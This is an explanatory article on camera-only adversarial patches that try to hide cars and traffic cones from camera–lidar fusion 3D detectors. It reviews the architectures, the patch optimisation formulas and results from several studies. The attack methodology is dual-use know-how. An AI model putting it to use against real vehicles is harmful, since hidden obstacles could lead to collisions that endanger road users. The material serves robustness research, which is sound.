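# Camera-only adversarial patches against camera–lidar fusion 3D detectors

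## How fusion detectors combine cameras and lidar, and where a patch enters

A camera–lidar fusion detector, or fusion detector, is a neural network that predicts where cars, pedestrians and other objects are around a vehicle. It combines camera images with a point cloud from lidar, a spinning laser scanner that measures distances. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that an attacker has optimised to cause a neural network to make mistakes when the pattern appears in an image. Because cameras and lidar give a vehicle two sources of information about most objects, engineers have often considered fusion a defence against such attacks. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023), the main study of the question, challenged that assumption with camera-only patches, which alter the camera images but leave the lidar data unchanged.

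### What each sensor measures

A camera records colour, edges and lighting at high resolution, which is usually enough to tell a bus from a lorry and locate it in the image, but it does not measure distance directly. With lidar, each returning laser pulse gives a point in space, accurate to about two centimetres on the scanner discussed below, but the points are sparse and carry little information about what kind of thing they lie on. In *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) gave these complementary strengths as the reason for combining the two sensors, and released a dataset of the same name in which both cover the full circle around the vehicle.

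The nuScenes vehicles carried six cameras, which took 1600 × 900 pixel images, and a 32-beam roof lidar, which turned 20 times a second and had a range of about 70 metres. Each camera took its image as the lidar swept past the centre of its view, so the image and the lidar points show nearly the same moment. The dataset contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, chosen from drives in Boston and Singapore, and annotators labelled the objects in two frames per second of footage. All the detectors in this section have published results on nuScenes, and *OmniScene* (2025), a paper on driving perception, still used it as a standard benchmark.

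Lidar records far fewer points on distant objects than on near ones. In nuScenes, an object three metres from the vehicle can contain as many as 12,000 lidar points, while one at 80 metres contains at most about 100. The camera therefore contributes more as distance increases. In *TransFusion*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2022) compared their fusion detector with its lidar-only version and found that images added 5.1 points of accuracy for objects within 15 metres and 8.4 points for objects beyond 30 metres.

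### Boxes, scores and mAP

A detector outputs a list of 3D boxes. Each box has a centre, a width, length and height, and a yaw angle, which is the direction the object faces as seen from above. Each box also has a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a detection score from 0 to 1, which is the detector's confidence in it. The user chooses a threshold below which a box no longer counts; Cheng and colleagues used 0.3. A patch that lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.4 has affected the network, but the object is still detected at that threshold.

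Accuracy over a whole set of frames needs a different number, and the usual one is mean average precision, or mAP. Caesar and colleagues count a predicted box as correct if its centre lies within a distance $d$ of a real object's centre, measured on the ground plane. Precision is then the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the score threshold raises recall, generally at the price of more false boxes, and the average precision (AP) for one class is the normalised area under the resulting curve, leaving out the part where precision or recall is below 10%. The final figure averages over all classes and over four values of $d$: 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. With $K$ classes (ten in the nuScenes detection task) and $A_k(d)$ for the average precision of class $k$ at distance $d$, that gives

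$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{A_k(0.5) + A_k(1) + A_k(2) + A_k(4)}{4}$$

Some papers report mAP as a fraction and others as a percentage. A box that is off by 1.5 metres sideways still counts as correct at the two larger distance thresholds but not at the two smaller ones. A fall in mAP after an attack can therefore come from boxes that vanished or from boxes that moved, and mAP alone does not distinguish them.

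### Three levels of fusion

Cheng and colleagues sort fusion systems by the stage at which the two kinds of data meet. (Other papers draw the lines somewhat differently, but this division is enough here.)

In decision-level fusion, the camera and the lidar each have a complete detector, and a later stage reconciles the two lists of objects. A camera-only patch can corrupt only the camera's list, so the outcome depends on how much weight the later stage gives that list. The system might detect that the lists disagree, but it would still need a way to choose between them. Cheng and colleagues report that the open driving systems Baidu Apollo and Autoware fuse in this way, but their own experiments, like most of the debate about camera-only patches, concern research detectors that fuse earlier.

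Data-level fusion uses one sensor's data to enrich the other's before the main detector runs. The example relevant to the attack experiments is *PointAugmenting* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2021), which runs a pretrained 2D detector on the camera images, looks up the image features at the pixel onto which each lidar point projects, and attaches them to that point. A 3D detector then processes the augmented points. This ties the camera's information closely to the lidar's geometry but discards most of it. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that fewer than 5% of camera features match a lidar point with a 32-beam scanner.

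Most recent detectors use feature-level fusion. A separate network for each sensor, called a backbone, first turns that sensor's data into features, which are vectors of numbers that each summarise a small region. The detector then merges the two sets of features, and a detection head computes boxes from the result. The merging step can be designed in many ways, and two designs show how different the path from an image feature to the final box can be.

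### BEVFusion: image features spread over a map

Two groups, one at MIT and one at Peking University with partners at Alibaba, each published a detector called BEVFusion in May 2022. Researchers call the detectors BEVFusion-MIT and BEVFusion-PKU. Both place camera and lidar features in a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down grid around the vehicle, and merge them there.

Suppose a pedestrian stands 12 metres ahead. In the MIT version, described by Liu and colleagues, the image backbone shrinks each picture to 256 × 704 pixels and turns it into a grid of 32 × 88 feature vectors, a few of which fall on the pedestrian. Since the picture does not give the distance, the network predicts for every vector a probability for each of 118 possible depths, from 1 to 60 metres in half-metre steps. It then places a copy of the vector at each of these depths along the camera's line of sight and multiplies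 each copy by its probability. If the depth prediction is good, the pedestrian's copies are strong near 12 metres and faint elsewhere. Six cameras produce about two million copies per frame. The network assigns each copy to a ground cell, 0.4 metres wide in the paper's example, and pools all the copies in a cell, whatever their height.

The lidar branch fills a grid of the same kind. For each cell, the network concatenates the camera and lidar vectors, and a small convolutional network mixes them. It also mixes neighbouring cells to compensate for wrong depth estimates, which put some camera features slightly out of place. From the merged grid, the detection head produces one heatmap per class, with peaks at object centres, and computes each object's size, rotation and velocity. The network keeps no separate lidar result to fall back on after merging the features.

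BEVFusion-PKU works in much the same way, but it was designed to cope with lidar failure. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFusion*, observed that earlier fusion detectors used lidar points to decide which image features to look up, and so produced nothing useful when the lidar failed. They made the camera branch fully independent of the lidar. It predicts depth from image features alone, so a change in the image can alter both what a feature vector contains and which ground cell it ends up in.

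The merging step has one further element. After concatenation and a convolution, the PKU network rescales the merged features $\mathbf{F}$ channel by channel:

$$f(\mathbf{F}) = \sigma\left(\mathbf{W} f_{\mathrm{avg}}(\mathbf{F})\right) \cdot \mathbf{F}$$

Here $f_{\mathrm{avg}}$ averages each channel over the whole grid, $\mathbf{W}$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The scaling is meant to emphasise the more useful channels. Because the average covers the whole grid, a large enough disturbance in one corner can in principle change the scaling everywhere.

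### TransFusion: lidar proposes, images refine

TransFusion, a transformer-based design by Bai and colleagues, starts with the lidar data. It computes a BEV grid from the lidar points, derives a heatmap from the grid for each class, and takes the highest local peaks as candidates. Each candidate becomes a query, a feature vector from which the detection head predicts one object. Each query has a position on the grid and a learned code for the class of its peak. A first transformer layer lets the queries gather information from the lidar features and predicts an initial box for each.

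Only then do the image features come in for this purpose. The network projects each initial box into the camera picture, and a second transformer layer gives the query access to that picture's features through attention, which means that it computes a weight for every feature and adds up the features accordingly. To keep the query from wandering off to unrelated parts of the image, the designers multiply these weights by a mask that is largest at the projected centre $(c_x, c_y)$ of the box and falls away around it:

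$$M_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{(i-c_x)^2 + (j-c_y)^2}{\sigma r^2}\right)$$

In this formula, $(i,j)$ is a position in the image feature map, $r$ is the radius of the circle that encloses the projected box, and $\sigma$ is now a constant that sets the width of the mask. For the pedestrian at 12 metres, this step gives a large weight to features on and around the body and almost no weight to a feature on the road several box-widths away. The network then predicts the final box from the updated query.

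In TransFusion, camera images help select candidate objects as well as add detail to them. The network projects image features onto the BEV grid with the help of the lidar features, derives a second heatmap from the combination and averages it with the lidar-only one, so that it can pick up objects with too few lidar points. This use of images adds relatively little, since removing it in a shortened training run lowered mAP by 0.8 points (from 65.6 to 64.8), while removing the attention to image features lowered it by 4.0 points.

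Misleading image features can also lower the detection score. Bai and colleagues compute this score as the geometric mean of the heatmap score and the final class probability, which the head predicts after the image features have been added. In a hypothetical example, both numbers start at 0.8, so the score is 0.8. If misleading image features lower the class probability to 0.05 and the heatmap score doesn't change, the score falls to $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.05} = 0.2$. A threshold of 0.3 would then remove the box, even though all the lidar points on the object are still there.

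### The other detectors in the experiments

*DeepInteraction* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) keeps separate image and lidar BEV feature maps throughout and repeatedly updates each with information from matching places in the other. The detection head then refines its candidate boxes in five layers, which alternately crop features from the image map and the lidar map at the current box's location.

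*Unifying Voxel-based Representation with Transformer for 3D Object Detection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents UVTR, which puts camera and lidar features into a shared space of voxels, small cubes that fill the volume around the vehicle. Unlike a BEV grid, this space keeps height, so features at head level and road level stay separate. A transformer then samples the space at positions the network has learned to choose.

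Attack studies also include a camera-only detector, *BEVFormer* (2022), for comparison. It starts from a grid of learned bird's-eye-view (BEV) queries that collect features from several cameras and from the BEV grid of the previous time step. Because it has no lidar, it has no unaffected second sensor to compensate for a patch's effects.

Besides the merging step, the detectors differ in their image backbones and training, so a difference in robustness between two of them could have any of several causes. Both BEVFusion versions use variants of the Swin Transformer, an attention-based backbone. DeepInteraction uses ResNet-50, a convolutional network, in its base version and a small Swin Transformer in its large one. The sources disagree about TransFusion's backbone. Bai and colleagues name DLA34, a convolutional network, for their nuScenes experiments, while Yang and colleagues list ResNet-50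 and Cheng and colleagues also describe a ResNet. Liu and colleagues trained all of BEVFusion-MIT, including the image backbone, whereas the TransFusion and DeepInteraction teams froze the image backbone and trained the rest.

### What a camera-only patch changes

An attacker with a camera-only patch controls a limited area of the picture. If $x$ is the clean picture, $p$ the pattern and $M$ a mask that is 1 where the patch appears and 0 elsewhere, the cameras deliver

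$$x' = x \odot (1 - M) + p \odot M$$

with $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The detector receives $x'$ together with the true point cloud. Cheng and colleagues search for the pattern that brings the detection scores as close to zero as possible, on average over many recorded frames, and they simulate how a flat print would look from the camera's position in each. An object patch sits on the thing that it is meant to hide, for instance the back of a car. A background patch lies on the road or another fixed surface and is meant to hide whatever happens to be near it.

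How an attacker can design a patch depends heavily on what they know about the detector. Cheng and colleagues assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the detector's architecture and all its weights, and can compute directly how each colour change would affect the scores. They also assume that the attacker has already recorded camera and lidar data of the target object or place. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the architecture or weights, and has to work from the detector's outputs or hope that a patch made against another detector also works on this one.

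Older work on adversarial examples mostly studied faint noise added to the whole picture. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, tested both noise and patches on driving detectors. Their noise could change every pixel, but by no more than 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice. Such noise is useful for probing a network, but an attacker would need access to the image data inside the vehicle to apply it. A patch covers only a small part of the view, but it can use any colours a printer can produce, and it has to keep working as the vehicle moves. Zhu and colleagues therefore attached patches to objects in 3D and projected them into the pictures, so that neighbouring cameras and successive frames showed the same physical pattern.

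Lidar spoofing targets the lidar instead of the camera. As Cheng and colleagues summarise it, the attacker detects the scanner's laser pulses with a photodiode and sends back pulses from a laser diode, which creates points where there is no object. Other researchers have built solid objects whose shape misleads the lidar and whose appearance misleads the camera. Because these objects corrupt both inputs, their success is little evidence of whether one uncorrupted sensor would have been enough for correct detection. Making them also takes more equipment, such as an industrial 3D printer, whereas a patch needs only ordinary printing.

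The assumption that the lidar data do not change is somewhat idealised. A flat sheet barely alters the shape of a car or a road, but lidar also records how strongly a surface reflects, and a large print may well reflect differently from paint or asphalt. It is not clear whether this difference would help the detector or the attacker.

### Two opposed expectations

One can argue from the structure of these networks that the patch ought to win. Cheng and colleagues do so with a toy model in which two image features, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and three lidar features, $b_1$ to $b_3$, combine into fused features $c_i$ with weights $w$:

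$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{2} w_{i,j}\, a_j + \sum_{j=1}^{3} w_{i,2+j}\, b_j$$

If a patch changes $a_1$ by an amount $\Delta_1$, each fused feature $c_i$ becomes $c_i + w_{i,1}\Delta_1$. Wherever the weight is not zero, the error mixes with the correct lidar values, and later layers process the sum. In this toy model, the error stays small if the weights are small, and the patch has no effect if the merging step never uses $a_1$, as could happen in a design that ignores most of the background.

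The opposite argument is that the intact lidar input will correct a corrupted camera input, rather than the corrupted input spoiling the merged result. When Liang and colleagues trained their system with the lidar branch of TransFusion, the camera branch alone reached 22.7% mAP, the lidar branch alone 64.9% and the two together 67.9%. Since nearly all the accuracy is available without the cameras, a fusion detector might be expected to find most objects even when the camera input is missing or false. This is also why combining sensors had a reputation for safety. Caesar and colleagues cite earlier work for the view that it provides redundancy "in the face of sabotage" as well as of ordinary failure. But the 64.9% comes from a network that learned to work from lidar alone, whereas a fusion detector has learned to rely on both inputs and has no built-in way to detect that one of them is false.

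## The case that a patch on the camera alone defeats fusion

Cheng and colleagues argue that a fusion detector is only as robust as its most vulnerable sensor, and that an attacker should target the camera because it is cheaper to attack than the lidar. If they are right, adding lidar to a camera system makes it more accurate in ordinary driving but not much harder to attack. They are most concerned about slow traffic and junctions, where a vehicle may be only a few metres behind another and could hit it if the detector no longer detects the vehicle ahead.

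Taken literally, the claim means that a patch should lower a fusion detector's scores about as much as it lowers a camera-only detector's. There is much better evidence for the weaker claim that a patch can push a fusion detector's score for a real object below the detection threshold, regardless of what the lidar has recorded.

### Redundancy and vetoes

A fusion detector computes one score for each box from the features of both sensors. If misleading image features can pull that score below the threshold, an attacker can hide a car by fooling only the camera, even when the lidar alone would have detected it. The usual argument for redundancy says the attacker has to fool both sensors, but it assumes that either sensor is enough to report an object, which is not true of a fusion detector.

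Some fusion designs cannot detect an object that the camera stage misses. Frustum PointNet, an early detector, first finds objects in the image and then examines only the lidar points in the wedge of space behind each 2D box, so it never processes the lidar points of a car it missed in the image. *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2021) excluded such designs from its experiments because any attack that fools the 2D detector also fools the whole system. The six fusion detectors that Cheng and colleagues attacked do not have this restriction built in, so whether the camera can override the lidar depends on what each network learned in training.

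Cheng and colleagues accept that the camera contributes less than the lidar to these networks' accuracy. In one test, they gave randomly chosen pixels random values or moved randomly chosen lidar points to random positions, and accuracy fell considerably more when they altered the lidar data. An attack through the camera could still be effective, because random damage mainly measures how well a network copes with missing image information. An attacker puts in different information, chosen to lower the score, and a network that copes well with noise may still react strongly to that.

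### Earlier attacks through the image

Park and colleagues had already found this combination in an older detector, AVOD, which takes in a camera picture and a point cloud together. They tested it on KITTI, a driving dataset that predates nuScenes. To see which sensor AVOD relied on, they took 600 samples and paired each sample's picture with the lidar data from every sample. Nearly all of the 360,000 pairs were mismatched, yet AVOD still found 91% of the objects present in the lidar data.

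Park and colleagues then optimised small changes to the camera images and left the lidar data alone. The changes made 94.17% of the 10,920 vehicles and 97.11% of the 7,585 pedestrians and cyclists that AVOD had detected disappear from its output. AVOD evidently relied mostly on lidar, yet the image could override it, which is why they called the image its "Achilles' heel". The lidar data did make it harder to get AVOD to report vehicles that did not exist. That attack worked in 89.1% of cases, but it took a median distortion per pixel of more than 1.3 on their scale, compared with roughly 0.28 for making real objects disappear.

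These changes could affect any pixel, and Park and colleagues computed them separately for each picture, so they were very different from a printed patch. In a second experiment, which was closer to one, they optimised a single pattern, resized it and pasted it onto one vehicle after another, and 64.03% of the vehicles disappeared from the detections. Patches of random noise in the same places hid none, so the effect did not come from merely covering part of the car. The 64% may be optimistic for new vehicles, since Park and colleagues seem to have optimised and scored the pattern on the same set of images.

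In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated an object up to about 1.6 metres wide and a metre high on the roof of a car, and optimised its shape and texture to hide the car from a fusion detector called MMF. Both sensors detect such an object, so this is not a camera-only attack. But the researchers could choose which branch of the network guided the optimisation, which let them find where the network was vulnerable. They ran the experiments on KITTI and on XENITH, a larger dataset from North American cities. The table gives the share of previously detected cars that MMF missed.

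| What guided the object's design | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random shape and texture) | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Lidar branch | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Image branch | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| Both branches | 32.8% | 43.2% |

An object designed through the lidar branch did only slightly better than a random one, whereas one designed through the image branch produced most of the attack's effect on KITTI and nearly all of it on XENITH. The random objects also added lidar points above the car but hid few cars, so the extra points cannot explain much of the effect, which came mainly through the image features. The object also produced some false boxes far behind the car, because MMF attached the object's image features to distant lidar points that appeared close to the object in the image.

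Tu and colleagues concluded that adding images makes a detector more vulnerable than lidar alone. Their results support this on XENITH, where an attack on a lidar-only detector hid 23.8% of cars, but not on KITTI, where it hid 31.9%, about as many as the best attack on the fusion detector. They counted a car as missed unless the overlap between its true box and a predicted box exceeded 70% of the area the two boxes covered together, so some of the missed cars may have had a misplaced box.

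Results from other kinds of detectors are mixed. In 2D detection, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) found that networks combining camera and lidar withstood attacks on one sensor better than single-sensor networks. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five camera–radar networks and found that disturbing the camera did much more harm than disturbing the radar.

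### How an image error reaches the score

In Cheng and colleagues' toy model, changing the first image feature by $\Delta_1$ adds $w_{i,1}\Delta_1$ to each fused feature $c_i$. As an invented example, suppose that all five input features equal 1 in a clean frame, and that $c_1$ has weights of 0.2 and 0.1 for the image features and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for the lidar features. Then $c_1 = 1.5$, and 1.2 of that comes from the lidar. If the detection score is $\sigma(2c_1 - 1)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, the clean score is 0.88.

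If the patch merely wipes out the first image feature, $\Delta_1$ is −1. The fused feature falls to 1.3 and the score to 0.83, which is harmless. This is roughly what happens when a camera is dirty or dark. But an optimised pattern may drive the feature to a value that it never takes in ordinary pictures. With $\Delta_1 = -10$, the fused feature becomes

$$c_1' = 1.5 + 0.2 \times (-10) = -0.5$$

and the score drops to 0.12. The lidar features still contribute their full 1.2, but the image error outweighs them. In this example the score passes below a threshold of 0.3 once $\Delta_1$ is lower than about −7.

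The same error reaches every other fused feature whose weight for the changed feature is not zero. For example, a fused feature with a weight of −0.1 would rise by 1.

The toy model shows that a patch can influence the result in any network that gives image features some weight, but not that the influence is large. The model doesn't specify the weights or $\Delta_1$, and a patch that covers a small part of the picture may be unable to produce a change of −7. Real networks also contain steps that limit or rescale extreme values, and the later layers may have learned in training to discount them. The algebra applies equally to lidar, because an error in a lidar feature would spread in the same way. The argument that a patch on the camera alone defeats fusion therefore also depends on image features being easy to push to extreme values, which only experiments can establish.

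### What the optimisation minimises

Cheng and colleagues look for a pattern $p$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,l)\sim D}\left[\mathrm{MSE}\big(f_s(x', l),\, 0\big)\right]$$

Here $D$ is a set of recorded frames, each with pictures $x$ and a point cloud $l$, and $x'$ is the picture with the patch in it. The function $f_s$ gives the detection scores that the attacker wants to lower. The attacker minimises the mean squared error (MSE) between these scores and zero, averaged over the frames ($\mathbb{E}$). Squaring gives the most weight to frames in which the attack is still failing. For example, a score of 0.7 contributes 0.49 to the average, while a score of 0.1 contributes 0.01.

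For an object patch, $f_s$ contains only the target's score, while for a background patch it contains the scores of every object the detector finds in the scene. Optimizing an object patch therefore neither encourages nor discourages effects on other objects.

The point cloud $l$ appears in the formula unchanged. Every time the optimisation tries a pattern, the detector also receives the true lidar data for that frame, so the search favours patterns that lower the score in spite of the lidar evidence. A pattern that would fool a camera-only network but fail against the combined input gains nothing. In a white-box attack, the computer works backwards from the score to each pixel to find the most effective colour change. For a pixel $x_i$ in the toy model, with $L$ for the quantity being minimised, the calculation is

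$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{2}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_k}\,w_{k,j}\right)\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The last factor is the effect of the pixel on an image feature, and the bracket is the effect of that feature on the loss through the three fused features. The product includes the fusion weights $w_{k,j}$, so a small colour change has more effect where the network gives image features more weight, and the attacker can compute exactly where that is.

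A pattern on the back of a moving car looks different in every frame. Cheng and colleagues therefore take the car's distance, sideways position and angle from its 3D box, calculate where each point of the patch would lie in space, and project it into the image using the camera's known geometry. The projection divides by distance, so with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, for example, a patch one metre wide covers 100 pixels at 10 metres and 50 pixels at 20 metres. Fine detail that works close up may disappear farther away, so averaging over frames favours coarser patterns that work at several distances.

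The optimisation also randomly varies the patch's brightness, contrast and saturation so that the result does not depend on one exact set of colours. All this makes the simulated patch behave more like a printed one, although it is still a flat image inserted into recorded pictures.

### One car in one clip

Cheng and colleagues ran their main test of object patches on a 260-frame nuScenes clip in which a vehicle drives close ahead of the recording car. They used the first half of the frames to make the patch and the second half to test it. The patch measured 1 metre by 1 metre and covered about a ninth of the vehicle's rear. The table shows the vehicle's mean detection score in the test frames and the mAP for the other cars, buses, pedestrians and motorcycles.

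| Detector | Target score, no patch | Target score, with patch | Fall | Other objects' mAP, no patch | Other objects' mAP, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 89% | 0.921 | 0.923 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 83% | 0.964 | 0.965 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.963 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | 76% | 0.954 | 0.955 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 | 0.168 | 76% | 0.956 | 0.958 |
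| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 | 0.219 | 69% | 0.965 | 0.968 |
| Mean of the six | 0.728 | 0.156 | 79% | 0.954 | 0.955 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.955 | 0.095 | 90% | 0.578 | 0.571 |

The mean score fell below the threshold of 0.3 in all six fusion detectors, although the lidar data still showed a vehicle straight ahead at close range. The mAP for other objects barely changed, so the patch did not disable the detectors in general. For this vehicle, the claim that the patch defeats fusion is nearly true even when taken literally, since the fusion detectors lost 79% of their score on average, compared with 90% for the camera-only BEVFormer. TransFusion lost almost as much as BEVFormer and ended with a lower score.

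TransFusion fell furthest, even though it takes its initial boxes from the lidar. Its attention mask gives most weight to image features near the centre of each projected box, which is a good defence against a pattern on the road but a poor one against a pattern on the object itself. Scoring matters too, because the final score combines a heatmap score with a class probability. If the heatmap score had stayed near 0.65, the class probability would have had to fall below 0.01 to give a final score of 0.070. This rough calculation from averages suggests how a lidar-based candidate can reach the last step and still be dropped.

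Averages also don't show how often the vehicle disappeared. BEVFusion-MIT's 0.219 could come from a score near 0.2 in every frame, in which case the vehicle would be missing throughout. It could also come from a score near 0.05 in three quarters of the frames and the normal 0.71 in the rest. The vehicle would then keep reappearing, and a tracking system might be able to use those detections.

The experiment compares a patched vehicle with a bare one and has no control with a random print of the same size, so part of the drop may come from covering a ninth of the vehicle's rear. That part is probably small, because the random patches that Park and colleagues tried hid no vehicles, though Park and colleagues used a different detector.

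A more serious limitation is that the experiment has one target in one clip. The test frames come from the same drive as the frames used to make the patch, in much the same light. All six detectors were tested on this one vehicle, so their results are not six independent confirmations. The clip may also have been easy for detection. BEVFusion-PKU reached an mAP of 0.956 on the other objects in it, compared with 0.679 on nuScenes as a whole, although differences in how the two figures were computed could explain some of the gap. Cheng and colleagues also tested object patches on another vehicle in a simulator, but only against DeepInteraction.

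The experiment is good evidence that intact lidar data do not guarantee detection, because one clear failure is enough to refute a guarantee. It provides little information about how often a patch would succeed on other vehicles and roads.

### A traffic cone in 86 scenes

A later study, *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026), tested a different object in far more scenes. It digitally placed a traffic cone 6.5 metres ahead of the vehicle in nuScenes recordings and optimised the cone's colours separately for each detector. In this part of the study, the cone's shape and simulated lidar points stayed the same, so only the camera input changed. Unlike a patch, the colouring could cover most of the cone. The test scenes were not used in the optimisation. The results cover only the 181 placements, in 86 scenes, where all three detectors recognised the ordinary cone.

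DeepInteraction's mean score for the cone fell from 0.543 to 0.028, and the cone dropped below the 0.3 threshold in every placement counted. Random colourings that changed the image by a similar amount did not lower the score. So for this detector, the effect that Cheng and colleagues found is not limited to one vehicle or one clip. However, a cone is a favourable target, because the simulation gave it at most 34 lidar points per sweep and a detector may well depend on the camera to recognise such a small object.

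BEVFusion-MIT gave a very different result. Its mean score fell only from 0.443 to 0.368, and the cone dropped below the threshold in 38 of 166 placements. When Cui and colleagues set the same limit on colour changes for all three detectors, the camera-only BEVFormer lost 87% of its score, DeepInteraction 76% and BEVFusion-MIT 15%. The literal claim that fusion is as weak as its weakest sensor fits DeepInteraction fairly well, but it does not fit BEVFusion-MIT at all.

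It is hard to tell why BEVFusion-MIT lost 69% of its score for the patched vehicle but so little for the cone. Cheng and colleagues made their patch for one particular vehicle and let it take any colours, whereas Cui and colleagues needed one colouring for many scenes and penalised colours that would look wrong on a cone. Their attack still worked on DeepInteraction under those restrictions, so the restrictions cannot be the whole explanation. Cui and colleagues knew every weight in BEVFusion-MIT and could recolour most of the cone, but the detector still found it in 128 of the 166 placements.

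## The case that untouched lidar limits the damage

BEVFusion-MIT still detected the recoloured cone in most placements, as expected if intact lidar data protect a fusion detector. The modest form of this view is that a camera-only patch harms a fusion detector less than it harms a camera-only detector. Strong evidence supports this when accuracy is averaged over many objects. The strict form is that the patch can at most cancel what the images add, so a patched fusion detector would still do as well as its lidar-only baseline (a comparable detector that never receives camera images). This form fits the results for ordinary image damage and some weak patches, but it fails for patches optimised for the objects in a particular scene.

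### How little clean accuracy depends on the camera

For five of the six fusion detectors they attacked, Cheng and colleagues collected published accuracy figures with and without camera images.

| Detector | mAP, lidar only | mAP, camera and lidar | Gain from the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInteraction | 0.692 | 0.699 | 0.007 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.649 | 0.679 | 0.030 |
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.689 | 0.034 |
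| UVTR | 0.609 | 0.654 | 0.045 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.576 | 0.664 | 0.088 |

TransFusion and BEVFusion-PKU reach about 95% of their full accuracy without images. BEVFusion-MIT depends most on the camera, but its lidar-only version still reaches 87%.

These detectors also use lidar data from more than one sweep, or turn of the scanner. Cui and colleagues describe how BEVFusion-MIT combines the current sweep with nine earlier ones, while DeepInteraction uses ten earlier ones. At 20 sweeps a second, that is about half a second of lidar data, all of which a camera-only patch leaves intact. Yu (2023), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, also found that current fusion methods fail when the lidar malfunctions, which shows their dependence on it.

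Ordinary image damage has the effect these figures would suggest. Zhu and colleagues applied 12 kinds of noise, blur and digital distortion to nuScenes images at medium severity. The worst was zoom blur, which smears the image outwards from its centre. It lowered the camera-only BEVFormer from 37.0 to 2.7 mAP (in percent), and the fusion detectors BEVFusion-MIT from 68.5 to 61.9 and TransFusion from 67.2 to 65.5. TransFusion's score after the blur is close to its score with no images, so making the images nearly useless removed roughly the gain that good images had provided. Blanking three of the six cameras also did little harm to the two fusion detectors.

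A detector that depends little on the camera in clean tests can still be vulnerable to an optimised pattern. In the table above, DeepInteraction gains the least from images, but its scores for the patched vehicle and the recoloured cone both collapsed.

### Patches fixed to objects in 3D

Zhu and colleagues provide the best evidence for the redundancy view, because they put patches on many objects and compared fusion detectors with camera-only ones under the same attack. They tested TransFusion, BEVFusion-MIT and five camera-only detectors on the nuScenes validation set.

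To make neighbouring cameras show the same physical pattern, Zhu and colleagues gave each patch a size in metres and a fixed place on the object's 3D box, from which they calculated where its four corners lie in space. For a corner at $(x_p, y_p, z_p)$ in lidar coordinates and a camera with projection matrix $\mathbf{T}$, the position $(u, v)$ in the picture follows from

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_c \\ y_c \\ z_c \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \mathbf{T} \begin{pmatrix} x_p \\ y_p \\ z_p \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (u, v) = \left(\frac{x_c}{z_c}, \frac{y_c}{z_c}\right)$$

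The four projected corners enclose a quadrangle in the picture. To fill it, the method works backwards and calculates for each pixel $(u, v)$ inside the quadrangle which point $(s, t)$ of the flat pattern should appear there:

$$s = \frac{a u + b v + c}{g u + h v + 1}, \qquad t = \frac{d u + e v + f}{g u + h v + 1}$$

Each corner gives two equations, so the four corners determine the eight coefficients $a$ to $h$. The shared denominator produces the perspective effect that makes the far edge of a patch look shorter than the near edge. A patch on the side of a bus may be a thin sliver in the front camera's image and almost a square in the side camera's, but both images show the same pattern.

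In the experiment closest to printed patches, every object in a scene received its own patch, which stayed the same for the whole scene. Zhu and colleagues call these patches temporally universal. With $N$ objects in the scene, they looked for patterns $p_1, \dots, p_N$ that solve

$$\max_{p_1, \dots, p_N} \; \mathbb{E}_{t} \left[ L\big(f(x'_t, l_t), \hat{y}_t\big) \right]$$

Here $x'_t$ is the set of patched images at time $t$, $l_t$ is the unchanged point cloud and $\hat{y}_t$ is the set of true boxes. The attacker raises $L$, the loss that the detector's designers minimised in training. This loss is a single number that measures how wrong the detector's output is.

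The other experiment covered only objects in the overlap between neighbouring cameras, where two images show the same patch from different angles. Zhu and colleagues optimised these patches separately for each frame, so a patch is consistent across cameras but can change between frames. The table gives mAP in percent for both experiments, with patch sizes relative to the object.

| Detector | Same patch all scene: none | 5% | 10% | Overlap objects, new patch each frame: none | 5% | 10% |
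|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 67.2 | 61.9 | 58.9 | 58.4 | 52.6 | 50.7 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 68.5 | 54.9 | 49.1 | 58.3 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 37.0 | 18.8 | 11.7 | 29.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 |

With a 10% patch on every object in the scene, TransFusion lost 12% of its accuracy, BEVFusion-MIT 28% and the camera-only BEVFormer 68%. The four other camera-only detectors ended between 1.7 and 9.5 mAP. Even under attack, BEVFusion-MIT was more accurate than any of the camera-only detectors on clean images. In the overlap regions, TransFusion lost 13%, BEVFusion-MIT 49% and BEVFormer 94%. These measurements contradict the claim that a fusion detector is only as robust as its camera, although BEVFusion-MIT's losses are large enough to matter.

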